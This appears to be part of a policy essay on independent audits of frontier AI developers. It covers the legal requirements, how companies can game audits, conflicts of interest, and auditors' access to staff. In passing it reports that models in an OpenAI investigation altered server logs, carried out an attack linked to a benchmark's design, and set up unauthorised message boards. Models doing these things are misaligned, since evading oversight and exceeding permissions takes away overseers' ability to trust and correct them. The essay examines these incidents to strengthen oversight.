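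Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, which will make it harder for a company to refuse outside scrutiny. California's SB 53 does not require audits, but large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in those assessments. A false description would break the law, but a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

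California's legislators have also considered rules for auditors. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Registration can help to remove dishonest auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to developers.

### How a company can game an audit

A developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose five evaluators are qualified, and each independently has an even chance of reaching a favourable conclusion. A developer that hired all five privately would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one favourable report, and it could publish only that. Publishing the best of twenty variants is the same kind of selective reporting. Publicly registering every audit before work starts would expose the practice, as would a rule that evaluators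 may always disclose that they did the work, even when they cannot disclose what they found.

Payment has a similar effect over a longer period, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be gentle this year. In Dyck and colleagues' study, auditors who exposed a client's fraud often lost that client. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The free use is unlikely to have made METR much more favorable to OpenAI, because METR needed it to do the job. METR's continuing need for access is a stronger reason for caution, and refusing payment doesn't remove that need.

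Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR separates its embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. Experts told Reuters that this was a concern.

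The stronger remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI safety tests are harder to recheck than chimney emissions because two competent evaluators may disagree about what a test should count. There are also few qualified AI evaluators to assign.

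Narrow scope is harder to prevent, because every audit has to leave something out. A company can agree to an honest examination of the question it is most comfortable with. At OpenAI's request, the METR and Redwood investigators looked at whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the attack. The question was reasonable, and the benchmark's many impossible tasks did help cause the behaviour, but the answer also places part of the responsibility outside OpenAI. The investigators listed what they had not been allowed to examine, so readers can judge the gaps. METR's October proposal would make it normal to disclose redactions and limits on access. It also calls for timely publication, because a finding published after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

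Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but each outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. Having evaluators work on company premises with company equipment reduces this risk, which is one of the best arguments for embedding them instead of sending them files.

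### What auditors need from staff

What an auditor finds in the records depends on what she thinks to look for. If she wants to know whether a model altered its logs, she can search for that, but if she has never heard of the problem, she may spend the week on something else. If the engineer could tell her to look at the runs that edit the server log, she would find the 30 runs within the hour. Without that help, she might read several of those runs' transcripts and see only ordinary maintenance commands.

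The investigation at OpenAI shows that staff can supply information missing from the data. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since May, well before the period under investigation. Staff also explained how they had assembled the transcripts, which helped the investigators judge what was missing. Korbak, the investigators' main technical contact, was later dismissed, which gives his successor cause to be more careful, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

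The terms of OpenAI's pilot make candour difficult. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview, so an engineer with an unwelcome view may never meet an assessor. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to the statement or Apollo can prove it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block a true statement that Apollo can't prove by declining to confirm it. For example, the only person who knows about a discarded run may be the one who deleted it. A fairer rule would let the assessor publish the statement as an unconfirmed claim, without the employee's name, alongside the company's reply.

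Anthropic's terms are better in this respect. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that its staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. METR has also proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy matters because employees are likely to give the official version if their manager is in the room or will read the notes.

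A company's permission to talk to outside evaluators still protects employees less than a legal right would. SB 53 does not cover such reports, so an engineer at Anthropic who tells METR about a false score relies mainly on the company's promise for protection. Internal auditors have an advantage because California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to colleagues with authority to investigate. Lawmakers could extend the same protection to reports to external auditors, at least where the law requires the audit.

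Some audits can succeed without help from insiders. Random samples of transcripts, job records and independent tests do not require an employee to risk speaking up, and they help guard against claims from employees who are mistaken or have a grudge. Road tests revealed excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars without an informant, but regulators then needed 18 months to establish the cause. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period.
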